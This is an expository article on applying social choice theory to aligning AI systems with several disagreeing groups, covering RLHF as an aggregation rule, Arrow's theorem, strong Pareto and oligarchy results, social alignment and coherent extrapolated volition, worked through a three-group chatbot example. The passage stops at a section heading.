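# Social choice axioms and consensus methods for aligning AI systems to several groups

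## The problem of several groups and the axioms used to judge a method

Social choice theory studies how people who want different things can reach a decision together. *Social choice theory* (List, 2013) describes it as a cluster of models about turning individual inputs, such as votes or judgments, into collective outputs. The Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda studied particular voting procedures in the eighteenth century. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow instead wrote down properties that a procedure ought to have, now called axioms, and asked which procedures have them. *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that Arrow took his axioms to be value judgments, which a reasonable person might reject.

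AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values, becomes a social choice problem when a system serves groups that disagree. Any answer a chatbot gives to a contested question suits some users better than others, so its developers combine conflicting preferences whether or not they intend to.

Developers usually align language models using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) lays out the steps. Annotators see a prompt with two responses and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a function r that gives each response a score. They assume, following the Bradley–Terry model from 1952, that an annotator picks response x over response y with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y))). This probability is one half when the scores are equal and approaches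 1 as r(x) − r(y) grows. They choose r to minimise the sum of log(1 + e^−(r(winner) − r(loser))) over all recorded comparisons, so a comparison adds a lot to the sum if the loser has a much higher score than the winner. Finally, they train the language model further to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty for moving far from the original model.

The standard procedure pools the comparisons without regard to who made them and treats disagreement between annotators as noise around one true score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, as an implicit aggregation rule. Halpern and colleagues restate a theorem that the reward model ranks responses exactly as the Borda count does, given unlimited comparisons and a score for each response that can be set independently. Under the Borda count, which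 presumably few developers chose on purpose, each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it.

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argued that developers should choose deliberately which people judge a system's outputs, by what criteria, and how to combine the judgments. Their paper drew on discussions at a Berkeley workshop in December 2023. They expected deliberate choices to make the system fairer and more widely accepted, and to improve its answers on matters of fact, since a varied group is less likely to miss something important. They warned that ad hoc methods might marginalise whole groups of stakeholders. The view has since spread, and *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) assumes that RLHF has a natural counterpart in social choice.

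The narrower idea of building AI on what groups already share is a few years older. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argued that the task is to find fair principles that people can endorse despite their different moral beliefs, and that finding the true moral theory would not be enough. One approach he considered was the philosopher John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people agree on a principle, each for their own reasons. Gabriel looked to human rights for the content of this consensus and found a difficulty that the formal methods also face. Rights against harm have wide support, but they rule out only some actions and give no guidance on the rest. Rights to goods such as health care would give a system more guidance, but far fewer people worldwide agree on them.

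### What goes in, who votes and what comes out

Groups can report their preferences as rankings, acceptances or utilities. A ranking gives the order of the options but not how much better one is than another. An acceptance is a yes or a no to each option. A utility is a number for how good an option is for the group. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, ask each voter for a utility for every option and a cut-off, and the voter accepts every option whose utility reaches the cut-off.

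Utilities hold the most information and are the hardest to obtain. Halpern and colleagues explain that with only one comparison from each annotator, nobody can tell a population that is indifferent between two responses from one split evenly into two camps with strong opposite views, because each response wins half the time in both populations. Under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the distribution of preference types.

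Voters can be organisations or written principles as well as individual people. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) imagine a chatbot that helps school students find a degree course. Its voters are educational authorities, parents' associations and eight educational institutions, and each institution hopes to be mentioned in the answer. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that written principles could also be voters, with the outputs ranked by how well they satisfy each principle. Small children and animals would need someone to vote on their behalf.

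Whether individuals or groups vote affects fairness. If one group has a million members and another has ten thousand, one vote per group gives each member of the smaller group a hundred times the weight of a member of the larger one.

Arrow required a method to output a ranking of all the options, but a chatbot needs only one response to send. The method of Dong and colleagues returns a set of options of any size, possibly empty, and leaves the final choice to someone downstream. A lottery over responses is another natural output, because language models already pick their responses partly at random. Conitzer and colleagues add that a system which always gives the same answer to a controversial question will leave out considerations from one side. The output can also be a reward function, since sorting the responses by score produces a collective ranking. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards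 in Alignment* (2026) tests reward functions against axioms in this way. Developers can also learn one reward per party and combine the rewards afterwards, as Zhong and colleagues did in 2024 according to *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026).

### Three groups and four responses

Suppose three equally large groups judge four responses to the question of whether a city should ban cars from its centre. Response a argues for the ban, b argues against it, c sets out both cases, and d is a refusal to discuss it. The table gives each group's utility for each response. Together, these utilities make up the profile, which is the list of all groups' preferences over the same options. A group accepts a response if its utility for that response is 5 or more.

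| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 10 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| G2 | 10 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| G3 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Sum | 20 | 12 | 17 | 4 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Product | 0 | 0 | 180 | 0 |
| Groups that accept it | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Response a wins by majority because it beats each of the others by two groups to one. It also has the highest utilitarian welfare, which is the sum of the utilities, with 20 against 17 for c. Maximin or egalitarian welfare scores a response by the utility of the worst-off group. By this measure c wins with 5, because every other response gives some group a utility of 0. Nash welfare, the product of the utilities, is also highest for c, at 6 × 6 × 5 = 180, and is 0 for every other response. All three groups accept c, though none ranks it first.

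The three welfare measures differ in how much the spread of utility matters. The sum does not depend on it at all. In an example from *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026), a population in which half the people have welfare 1 and the other half 0 scores the same as one in which everybody has 0.5. Maximin gives absolute priority to the worst-off. Economists came to take it seriously through Rawls, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* notes that Rawls applied his principle to primary goods, not utilities. The product also favours an even spread, but less absolutely, and it is zero whenever any group's utility is zero. The lead of c over a is therefore less solid than 180 against 0 suggests. If G3's utility for a rose from 0 to 2, the product for a would be 200 and a would win, but c would still have the highest minimum.

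The Borda count ties responses a and c at six points each, so a reward model that can give each response any score, fitted to unlimited comparisons from these three groups, would score them equally.

### The axioms

The axioms below apply to methods in general, and the example supplies a case for each.

| Axiom | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The method returns a result for every possible profile | It must still work if G3 comes to rank d first |
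| Completeness | The result ranks or ties every pair of options | A result that places c above d and leaves a and c uncompared fails |
| Transitivity | If x is above y and y is above z, then x is above z | With a above c and c above b, a must be above b |
| Unanimity (Pareto) | If every group prefers x to y, x ranks above y | All three groups prefer c to d, so c must rank above d |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) | The collective ranking of x and y depends only on how the groups rank x and y | G3 can change its opinion of b without disturbing the order of a and c |
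| Independence of other candidates | Whether the method accepts an option depends only on the groups' attitudes to that option | G3's view of b has no bearing on whether c passes |
| Anonymity | Swapping the names of the groups does not change the result | If G1 and G3 trade preferences, the result stays the same |
| Neutrality | Renaming the options changes the result only by the same renaming | A method that falls back on the refusal d whenever groups disagree fails |
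| Non-dictatorship | No single group's strict preferences always prevail | "Copy G3's ranking" fails |
| Majority criterion | An option that more than half of the groups rank first wins | Response a must win |
| Strategy-proofness | No group gains by misreporting its preferences | G3 should have no reason to pretend that it likes c less than it does |
| Independence of clones | Adding a near-copy of one option does not change how the others fare | A reworded version of b should neither help nor hurt a |

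Hardly anyone objects to unanimity, but authors use the word for conditions of different strength. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) require only that a method pick the best outcome when all agents have exactly the same preferences, which almost never happens. The version in the table applies to any pair of outcomes on which everyone agrees. Bachmann and colleagues list a stronger version, which they call Pareto efficiency: if nobody prefers y to x and at least one party prefers x, the system should not choose y. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that even the table's version conflicts, on an unrestricted domain, with giving each person a private sphere in which their own preferences decide.

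IIA is much more controversial. The Borda count violates it, as the example shows. If G3 changes its ranking from b, c, d, a to c, b, d, a, every group still ranks a and c in the same order as before. But a and c are no longer tied, because c now has seven points and a has six.

It is debatable whether violating independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is a fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a case against IIA that Gerry Mackie built on the American presidential election of 2000. It seems right that the collective ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush should not depend on what voters think of Abraham Lincoln, but less right that it should not depend on what they think of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot. The best argument for IIA concerns manipulation, since a voter under the Borda count can help a favourite by dishonestly ranking its main rival last. Language models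 add another reason to want IIA. The candidate responses are whatever another model happened to generate, so a score that changes with the other responses in the batch depends partly on chance.

That worry is sharpest for clones, which are nearly identical options. Conitzer and colleagues describe a group in which 52% prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options and its supporters split evenly between them, each floor gets 26% of first places and the Indian restaurant wins with 48%. Near-copies are common among chatbot responses, so the same vote splitting can happen there.

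The same paper gives an example of strategic feedback. Three evaluators value a response at 3, 6 and 6, for an average of 5. If the first evaluator reports 0 instead of 3, the average drops to 4, closer to that evaluator's true value of 3. The median is 6 in both cases.

Anonymity is probably fair in elections. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether it is fair for AI systems, since some evaluators may have more experience than others. Bachmann and colleagues add that an AI system may affect some stakeholders far more than others, and that a system can satisfy anonymity by ignoring everyone.

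Unlike the other criteria on the list, the majority criterion conflicts with the purpose of consensus methods. Any method that returns c alone in the example fails it.

### Arrow's theorem and the ways around it

Arrow proved that some of these axioms cannot hold together. Suppose that there are finitely many voters and more than two options, and that each voter ranks all the options, with ties allowed. Then no method for turning such profiles into a collective relation satisfies unrestricted domain, completeness, transitivity, unanimity, IIA and non-dictatorship. (The usual statement has five conditions, because it folds completeness and transitivity into one.)

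Pairwise majority voting satisfies unanimity and IIA and has no dictator, but its collective preferences can form a cycle. If one voter ranks x, y, z in that order, a second ranks y, z, x and a third ranks z, x, y, then two of the three prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x. In the car-ban example there is no cycle, and majority voting gives the order a, c, b, d. But Arrow's theorem concerns all possible profiles, and with three groups and four options there are 421,875 of them.

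Restricting which profiles are allowed is one way around the theorem. Suppose the options lie along a line and each voter likes an option less the further it is from that voter's favourite point. Majority voting with an odd number of voters then always yields a ranking. The example does not fit this pattern, because only the two options at the ends of the line can come last, and three options (d, b and a) each come last for some group. Developers who serve groups with different values can hardly count on the groups' preferences fitting this pattern.

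Anonymity is stronger than non-dictatorship, so any method that treats the groups alike must give up another of Arrow's conditions or change the problem. Voting rules such as the Borda count give up IIA. Conitzer and colleagues describe this as the general lesson of the literature for anyone who wants to aggregate rankings without dictators or small groups with a veto.

Sums, products and minimums of welfare still produce a complete ranking, but they require more information than the groups' rankings provide. Arrow allowed only rankings because he thought that adding one person's utility to another's "seems to make no sense". In the example, the totals of 20 for a and 17 for c are meaningful only if a point of utility for G1 is worth as much as a point for G3. For those who accept such comparisons, a 1955 theorem by John Harsanyi, which Wojtowicz and colleagues invoke, supports using sums.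 Those who doubt the comparisons have reason to look at what the groups share.

The consensus methods do that in different ways and have different drawbacks. One keeps only the options that every group accepts, which here leaves only c. Each group says yes or no to each option instead of ranking them, so the method can satisfy independence of other candidates. However, it does not order the options that pass, and sometimes none pass.

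A second method, the proportional veto core, lets each coalition of voters block a share of the options in proportion to its size and keeps the options that no coalition can block. Hervé Moulin first studied it in 1981 and 1982, according to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026). The method violates independence of other candidates, because whether a coalition can block an option depends on how many other options its members all prefer to it.

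Other methods search for statements or ratings supported by groups that usually disagree, and sometimes an AI system drafts the statements. These methods drop Arrow's assumption of a fixed list of options, and they generally return a few winners instead of a full ranking.

The most cautious method ranks two options only where no group objects and leaves every other pair unranked. This strong Pareto rule produces a transitive but incomplete ranking, which economists call a quasi-ordering. In *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, Weymark (1984) showed that without completeness, Arrow's other conditions lead to an oligarchy, a set of voters who decide when they agree and can each block when they do not. He then derived the strong Pareto rule from axioms. For the three groups and four responses, the rule places c above d. It leaves the other five pairs unranked, including a and c, so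 it does not determine which response the chatbot should send.

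## Keeping only the comparisons on which all groups agree

### The strong Pareto rule

Under the strong Pareto rule, option x ranks at least as high as option y exactly when every group ranks x at least as high as y. So x ranks strictly above y if no group prefers y and at least one prefers x, and the two tie only if every group is indifferent between them. If some groups prefer x and others prefer y, the rule leaves the pair unranked. If each group's ranking is written as a set of ordered pairs, the rule keeps the intersection of those sets.

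Most of the axioms are easy to verify. Bossert and Suzumura (2006), in *A Characterization of Consistent Collective Choice Rules*, note that the rule satisfies unrestricted domain, anonymity, neutrality, IIA and a strong form of unanimity. IIA holds because how the rule treats a pair of responses depends only on how the groups rank that pair. In the car-ban example, if G3 came to prefer c to b, all three groups would agree on that comparison and the rule would add it, but a and c would remain unranked. For the same reason, adding a reworded copy of b cannot change how the other responses are ranked.

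The rule is transitive because each group's ranking is transitive. If every group ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then every group ranks x at least as high as z, and so does the rule. Condorcet's cycle therefore cannot arise. In his example, one voter disagrees with each majority preference in the cycle, so the rule leaves the options unranked relative to each other.

The rule fails completeness, and it usually leaves many pairs of options unranked. If groups ranked the options independently and at random, three groups would agree on any given pair one time in four, and ten groups one time in 512. Real groups agree more often than that, but adding a group can only remove comparisons, because it can't settle a pair that the other groups dispute.

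The rule can still narrow the choice. Weymark defends incomplete rankings partly by noting that a finite list always contains at least one option that no other option beats. In the example, no option beats a, b or c, so the rule eliminates only the refusal, d. The rule fails the majority criterion because it does not single out a, which two of the three groups rank first.

### Calling disputed pairs ties

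Sen studied the Pareto extension rule, which makes the result complete by treating these disagreements as ties. Under this rule, x ranks at least as high as y if at least one group strictly prefers x or if every group is indifferent between them.

| Pair | Prefer the first | Prefer the second | Strong Pareto rule | Pareto extension rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c and d | G1, G2, G3 | none | c above d | c above d |
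| a and b | G1, G2 | G3 | unranked | tie |
| a and c | G1, G2 | G3 | unranked | tie |
| a and d | G1, G2 | G3 | unranked | tie |
| c and b | G1, G2 | G3 | unranked | tie |
| b and d | G1, G3 | G2 | unranked | tie |

These ties are not transitive. Response c ties with a, and a ties with d, but c ranks above d. Economists call such a ranking quasi-transitive because only its strict part is transitive.

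According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sen showed in 1969 that a complete, quasi-transitive ranking is compatible with all of Arrow's other conditions, though he added that people would not generally find his method attractive. In 1970 he showed which axioms single out the Pareto extension rule. Weymark's 1984 theorem does the same for the strong Pareto rule, and the two results are stated in almost the same words.

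Both assume at least three options and finitely many voters, who each rank all the options, with ties allowed. Both impose unrestricted domain, IIA, anonymity and the strong Pareto principle. This last axiom, which is distinct from the rule of the same name, requires that x rank at least as high as y if every voter ranks x at least as high as y, and strictly higher if some voter also strictly prefers x.

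- Sen (1970): if the result must always be complete and quasi-transitive, a method satisfies these four axioms if and only if it is the Pareto extension rule.
- Weymark (1984): if the result must always be transitive but may be incomplete, a method satisfies the same four axioms if and only if it is the strong Pareto rule.

(Each theorem also requires that every option rank at least as high as itself, which excludes nothing of interest.)

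For a single choice from a fixed list, the two rules often give the same result. Weymark points out that if no voter is indifferent between any two options, both rules leave the same options unbeaten. The difference matters when someone combines several comparisons, because a tie suggests that one option can be substituted for the other. Duddy and Piggins (2016), in *Oligarchy and soft incompleteness*, prefer Weymark's approach because transitivity seems to them a more compelling requirement than completeness. They cite Robert Aumann's doubts about completeness as a standard even for one person's preferences, and argue that the case against it is even stronger for a group.

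### Why every voter ends up with a veto

Sen's and Weymark's theorems rest on a more general result about oligarchies. Allan Gibbard proved the version for complete rankings in 1969–70 but did not publish it until 2014, in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*. He was responding to Frederic Schick, who had hoped to escape Arrow's theorem by letting social indifference be intransitive. Gibbard found that every method with Arrow's remaining properties then has a unique group of voters who settle any issue on which they agree and produce a tie on any issue that divides them. Weymark's oligarchy theorem is the counterpart for incomplete rankings, where disagreement within the group leaves the two options unranked.

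The proof uses decisive coalitions. A coalition is decisive if, whenever all its members prefer one option to another, the collective ranking places that option higher, whatever everyone else thinks. Unanimity makes the coalition of all voters decisive. The next step is to determine how small a decisive coalition can be.

A preliminary step shows that a coalition with power over one pair of options has power over every pair. Suppose the method places x above y whenever all members of a coalition prefer x and everyone else prefers y. Let the members rank x first, y second and z third, and let everyone else rank y above both x and z. The method places x above y because of the coalition, and y above z because all voters agree. By transitivity, it places x above z. We made no assumption about how the other voters rank x against z, and under IIA the result for those two options cannot depend on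 anyone's opinion of y. The coalition is therefore decisive for x over z. Similar arguments show that it is decisive for every other pair.

Now take any two decisive coalitions and give the voters these rankings:

| Voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Members of both coalitions | x, y, z |
| Members of the first only | z, x, y |
| Members of the second only | y, z, x |
| Members of neither | z, y, x |

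Everyone in the first coalition prefers x to y, so x ranks above y. Everyone in the second prefers y to z, so y ranks above z. By transitivity, x ranks above z. Only the voters in both coalitions prefer x to z, and everyone else prefers z to x, so by the preliminary step the voters in the overlap are decisive on their own. The overlap cannot be empty, because then all voters would prefer z to x and ranking x above z would violate unanimity. With finitely many voters, taking overlaps repeatedly leads to a smallest decisive coalition, which is contained in all the others. Weymark notes that this structure of decisive coalitions, which mathematicians call a filter, does not depend on completeness.

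Each member of the smallest decisive coalition has a veto. Suppose that some members prefer x to y but the method places y above x. Add an option w. The members who prefer x to y rank w between the two, the other members rank it below both, and all outsiders rank it first. The whole coalition prefers x to w, so the method places x above w and, by transitivity, y above w. But the only voters who prefer y to w are the members who did not prefer x to y. They would then form a smaller decisive coalition, which contradicts the assumption that the original coalition was the smallest.

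The last step of the argument uses anonymity. If the smallest decisive coalition left anyone out, swapping a member's name with an outsider's would produce a different smallest coalition. But under anonymity, swapping names changes nothing. The coalition must therefore include everyone, which gives everyone a veto. When nobody objects, the strong Pareto principle determines the ranking. This settles every case, so the rule must be the strong Pareto rule.

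The car-ban example also shows why requiring both completeness and full transitivity leads back to a dictator. Suppose G1 and G3 both belong to the oligarchy. They disagree about a and c, and about a and d. Neither may overrule the other, so a complete ranking must make both pairs ties. Full transitivity then makes c and d a tie, which contradicts all the groups' preference for c over d. The contradiction disappears only if the oligarchy has a single member, who is then a dictator.

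Weymark describes a trade-off between spreading power widely and ranking many pairs. If G1 and G2 were the only oligarchs, the method would rank every pair except b and d, the only pair on which they disagree. G3 would have no say whenever the other two agreed. With G3 included, five of the six pairs go unranked.

### Paralysis, and two ways to reduce it

Gibbard called his system a liberum veto oligarchy, after the right of any deputy in the old Polish parliament to block its decisions, and thought it a terrible way to govern a large group. A small group of oligarchs can impose its will on everyone else, but a large one rarely agrees. When the system treats everyone equally, he wrote, social decision is "paralyzed by the slightest controversy". In *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, also published in 2014, he called the system vastly unsatisfactory.

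The objection applies fully to the strong Pareto rule. If 999 groups prefer x to y and one prefers y, the rule leaves the pair unranked, just as it would if the groups were evenly split. Mistakes have the same effect as real objections. Suppose all groups prefer x to y, but each accidentally reports the opposite 5% of the time. The rule then keeps the comparison about 86% of the time with three groups and about 36% of the time with twenty.

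Duddy and Piggins reply that a veto need not be so strong. They let the collective preference for x over y take any value from 0 to 1, rather than just yes or no, and interpret this value as the degree to which it is true that x is socially preferred. Their proportional rule sets the value, p(x, y), to the share of voters preferring x among those who are not indifferent. In the example, p(c, d) is 1, while p(a, c) is 2/3 and p(c, a) is 1/3. Everyone keeps a weak veto, since anyone who prefers y to x can stop p(x, y) from reaching 1, but no one can push it down to 0 alone. They call this soft incompleteness, because the statement that a is better than c is neither fully true nor fully false.

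Whether the rule escapes the oligarchy theorem depends on what transitivity means for degrees. One might require p(x, z) to be at least as large as the smaller of p(x, y) and p(y, z). The proportional rule fails this test on Condorcet's cycle, where p(x, y) and p(y, z) are both 2/3 but p(x, z) is only 1/3. A weaker requirement, named after the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, is

p(x, z) ≥ p(x, y) + p(y, z) − 1.

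In the cycle both sides equal 1/3, so the rule just passes. Duddy and Piggins prove that it always passes, because anyone who prefers z to x must also prefer z to y or y to x. The opposition to x over z therefore cannot exceed the combined opposition to x over y and y over z.

Their main theorem shows that if two degrees above zero must always combine to a degree above zero, as under the stricter requirement, then unrestricted domain, unanimity and IIA again imply an oligarchy whose members can each force a degree of 0. If two positive degrees can combine to 0, as one half and one half do in Łukasiewicz's formula, then methods with only weak vetoes exist when there are at least three voters.

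This only partly answers Gibbard. The degrees distinguish one objector from five hundred, which the strong Pareto rule does not. But a chatbot still has to send one response, and a degree of 2/3 for a over c does not determine which one. Acting on every degree above one half would be majority voting, which can produce cycles.

Bossert and Suzumura reduce the paralysis without using degrees. They replace transitivity with a weaker property, consistency, which rules out any cycle in the collective ranking that includes a strict preference. They keep unrestricted domain, anonymity and the strong Pareto principle, and strengthen IIA to a form of neutrality that treats all pairs alike. A method that satisfies these axioms can overrule objectors only if they make up less than 1/k of the voters who are not indifferent, where k is the number of options. With four responses and 1,000 voters, none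 indifferent, a method can rank x above y even if as many as 249 voters prefer y.

The threshold has an intuitive explanation. No single voter's ranking goes round in a circle, so in any collective cycle each voter objects to at least one step. A cycle among k options has at most k steps. If fewer than 1/k of the voters object at each step, there are not enough objections to go round, and the cycle cannot occur. (Indifferent voters make the proof longer.)

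This is an improvement for a developer with many annotators and a short list of candidate responses. It doesn't help with three groups and four responses, because only the strong Pareto rule satisfies the axioms when there are at least as many options as voters. The new methods can also produce rankings that are not transitive. In one of Bossert and Suzumura's examples, four voters prefer x to y by three to one and y to z by three to one, but split evenly over x and z, so x and z are left unranked.

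### What a system can do with an unranked pair

An AI system that follows the strong Pareto rule needs another instruction for disputed pairs. The obvious options are keeping a default, deferring to people, or choosing at random, but each adds something the groups did not agree on.

Suppose the system keeps its default unless all groups favour a change. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes a similar assumption in its model of AI assistance, where a player falls back on a fixed act whenever the alternative is not better. In the car-ban example, a system whose default is the refusal d would switch to c, which all groups prefer to d, and stay there, while a system that started with a would keep it. Whoever sets the default therefore has much power over the outcome, and the system as a whole violates neutrality, although the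 strong Pareto rule satisfies it.

Deferring avoids this favouritism, but in the example it would leave five of the six comparisons to someone who then needs their own method for deciding them. It also presupposes that the system can detect when groups disagree. The same 2025 paper objects that developers generally make annotators choose between two responses and do not let them call the responses incomparable. The strong Pareto rule is particularly sensitive to such forced choices. If G3 had no real view about c and d and tossed a coin, half the time the toss would remove the only comparison on which the three groups agree.

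Choosing at random looks fairer. The system could send each of the unbeaten responses a, b and c a third of the time. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) argued that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not maximise a single objective function, and proposed using partially ordered preferences or a probability distribution over complete rankings instead. With such a distribution, the system could draw at random from the twelve complete rankings of the four responses that place c above d, and send the response at the top. It would then send c half the time, and a and b a quarter of the time each.

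If the groups judge lotteries by average utility, both lotteries are worse here than sending c every time. Sending c gives the groups utilities of 6, 6 and 5. An even chance of a, b and c gives them averages of 6, 5.33 and 5, and the draw from twelve rankings gives 6, 5.5 and 5. G2 therefore prefers c to either lottery, and the other two groups are indifferent. The strong Pareto rule cannot show this, because the groups' rankings of single responses contain no information about lotteries. Clones are also a problem again, since adding a reworded version of b to the list would raise the share of answers against the ban from a third to a half under the even draw.

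The worst mistakes come from making choices one step at a time. Suppose that a chatbot sends c and its developer considers replacing it with a. The groups disagree about which is better, so the developer treats the change as permissible and makes it. Later someone proposes replacing a with d. The groups disagree again, since G3 prefers the refusal to an argument for the ban, so the developer makes this change too. The chatbot now refuses to discuss the question, although all three groups prefer c to d, the one comparison on which they agree. A developer who compares each new version of a system only with the previous one can make this mistake.

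The Pareto extension rule practically invites the error by calling c and a equally good. The strong Pareto rule does not, but it gives no warning either if the system treats "unranked" as permission to switch. There are several ways to guard against it:

- Change only when all groups agree. The move from c to a then never happens, at the cost of giving the default the power described above.
- Remember the options passed over, and never adopt one that all groups rank below any of them. The system may then move from c to a, but not from a to d.
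- Fix one complete ranking that respects all the agreed comparisons, and use it for every choice.

The last remedy is always available for the strong Pareto rule. Bossert and Suzumura cite Edward Szpilrajn's 1930 theorem that any transitive but incomplete ranking can be extended to a complete one, and Suzumura's later result that consistency is necessary and sufficient for such an extension. The Pareto extension rule does not satisfy consistency. In the example, it ranks c above d, d tied with a, and a tied with c. This cycle contains a strict preference, so no complete and transitive ranking can preserve all three comparisons.

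Another safeguard is to postpone the decision instead of making it at each step. In 1973 the economist Charles Plott studied choice by "divide and conquer", in which one splits the options into smaller sets, chooses from each set, and then chooses again from what is left. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he found that quasi-transitivity is enough to make the outcome independent of how one splits the options. This works because a choice may include several options. If a system compares a with d, and b with c, it keeps all four, and c eliminates d in the final round. If the system discarded c in the first round, d could survive.

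### Social alignment as a partial ordering

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, base a definition of AI alignment on comparisons that all groups agree on. They distinguish direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it pursues society's goals and takes into account everyone it affects. In one of their examples, a recommendation model keeps users engaged but also polarises them politically. If the operator learns of the polarisation and keeps running the model, the model is directly aligned but socially misaligned.

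Ideal social alignment would require a complete social ranking, and Korinek and Balwit cite Condorcet and Arrow to explain why one generally does not exist. They therefore use only the comparisons on which society agrees, which form a partial ordering. A system is socially aligned if its choices fit this ordering, and it violates social alignment if it chooses what society generally agrees is worse. They see human rights and the European Union's data protection law as existing examples of such partial agreement.

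The definition gives a system no instructions where society disagrees. Korinek and Balwit divide these situations into two kinds. Sometimes people disagree about the best choice but agree that operators should be free to make it, as when companies design products or compete for customers. In other cases any choice will be contentious, and they leave it to governance to resolve the conflict. They also expect larger groups to agree on less, so a system that serves a single company would have more guidance than one that serves humanity.

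This standard is quite permissive. In the car-ban example, only the refusal would count as misaligned, since c was available and everybody preferred it. A chatbot that always argued for the ban would pass, although G3's utility for that response is 0.

Strict unanimity would be more permissive still, because operators are members of society too. An operator who profits from a polarising model presumably prefers running it to shutting it down, and that one preference would leave the two options unranked. Korinek and Balwit allow a lower standard, such as near-universal agreement, partly so that more options can be compared. They mention saving lives and not discriminating against minorities as goals that society generally supports even if a small fraction of people do not.

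Bossert and Suzumura's threshold shows that this relaxation can produce cycles. Suppose 100 voters rank 100 options arranged in a circle. The first voter starts the ranking at option 1 and goes round, the second starts at option 2, and so on. Then 99 of the 100 voters prefer each option to the next one, all the way round the circle. A standard of 99% agreement would therefore produce a cycle, which is not a partial ordering. Such preferences are unlikely in practice, but the example shows that a fixed percentage rules out cycles only for a limited number of options. This limit matters for language models because they can produce far more responses than there are people to judge them.

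### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an older and much more ambitious proposal, Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that a future superintelligent AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had developed further together. The AI should then act where those wishes cohere.

Yudkowsky explains extrapolation with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition is for box B. Harder cases involve wishes that Fred would give up after years of learning and reflection. In these cases, an extrapolation may be unpredictable (which Yudkowsky calls "spread"), contradict itself ("muddle"), or end up so far from the present Fred that he could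 hardly understand it ("distance").

The test for agreement is looser than the strong Pareto rule and uses more information. Coherence grows as more people want something and want it more strongly, and shrinks when others clearly and strongly oppose it. A weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might fail against a strong, clear preference held by 10%. Nobody has an automatic veto, but the method has to compare the strength of different people's wishes, which Arrow thought was meaningless.

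Yudkowsky also wanted it to be easier to block agreement than to create it, and to require less consensus to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose humanity's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can follow. He argued that this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake there is. This asymmetry deliberately departs from neutrality, because it treats options that steer the future differently from options that only rule something out.

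When extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the AI "does not guess". It leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or shuts down in a controlled way. Such complete deferral suits a system that is about to reshape the world better than a chatbot that has to reply to a user.

Yudkowsky had doubts about the consensus requirement within days, and he left them in the essay. If changing the initial rules requires broad agreement, the programmers' first attempt may be almost impossible to improve, and the requirement itself is hard to abolish. This is Gibbard's paralysis applied to the rules themselves. Yudkowsky came to think that a strong enough majority of wishes might have to be able to rewrite the starting procedure outright.

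Whether extrapolation would increase agreement is an open question. Yudkowsky hoped that growing up "farther together" would help, but better information can destroy an agreement as easily as create one. The three groups would agree on a second comparison if G3 learned something that made it prefer a to d, but they would agree on none if G1 instead learned something that made it prefer the refusal to c. In an online discussion titled *CEV*, one commenter argued that coherence becomes harder the further one extrapolates, because people's ideals differ more than their everyday wishes do. The commenter proposed first finding what people's present wishes have in common, and only then extrapolating it. This would start from something observable, but it would exclude any agreement that people could reach only by learning more.

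Later writers have mostly rejected the hope for a single endpoint. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) argues against organising alignment around a hidden goal shared by all of humanity that AI must help discover. It mentions that some people regard preventing AI from killing everyone as a goal minimal enough to be uncontroversial. *Positive Alignment* (2026) likewise does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to one coherent endpoint, and starts from a messy collection of actors with many different goals. Neither objection rules out a method that acts only on partial agreement, since such a method does not need people to converge on everything, but both suggest that the agreed part may be small.

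*Position* (2026) objects to relying on what people want. It proposes instead a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, which it defends as preconditions for achieving almost any goal, and it leaves room for pluralism above that floor. Developers can check accuracy and competence today, but nobody can check an extrapolation of humanity's wishes. However, the floor does not rest on agreement and can overrule it. If an idealised humanity endorsed some benevolent deception, an AI built on Yudkowsky's proposal would deceive, while one built on the floor would refuse, violating unanimity.

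## Keeping only the options that every group accepts

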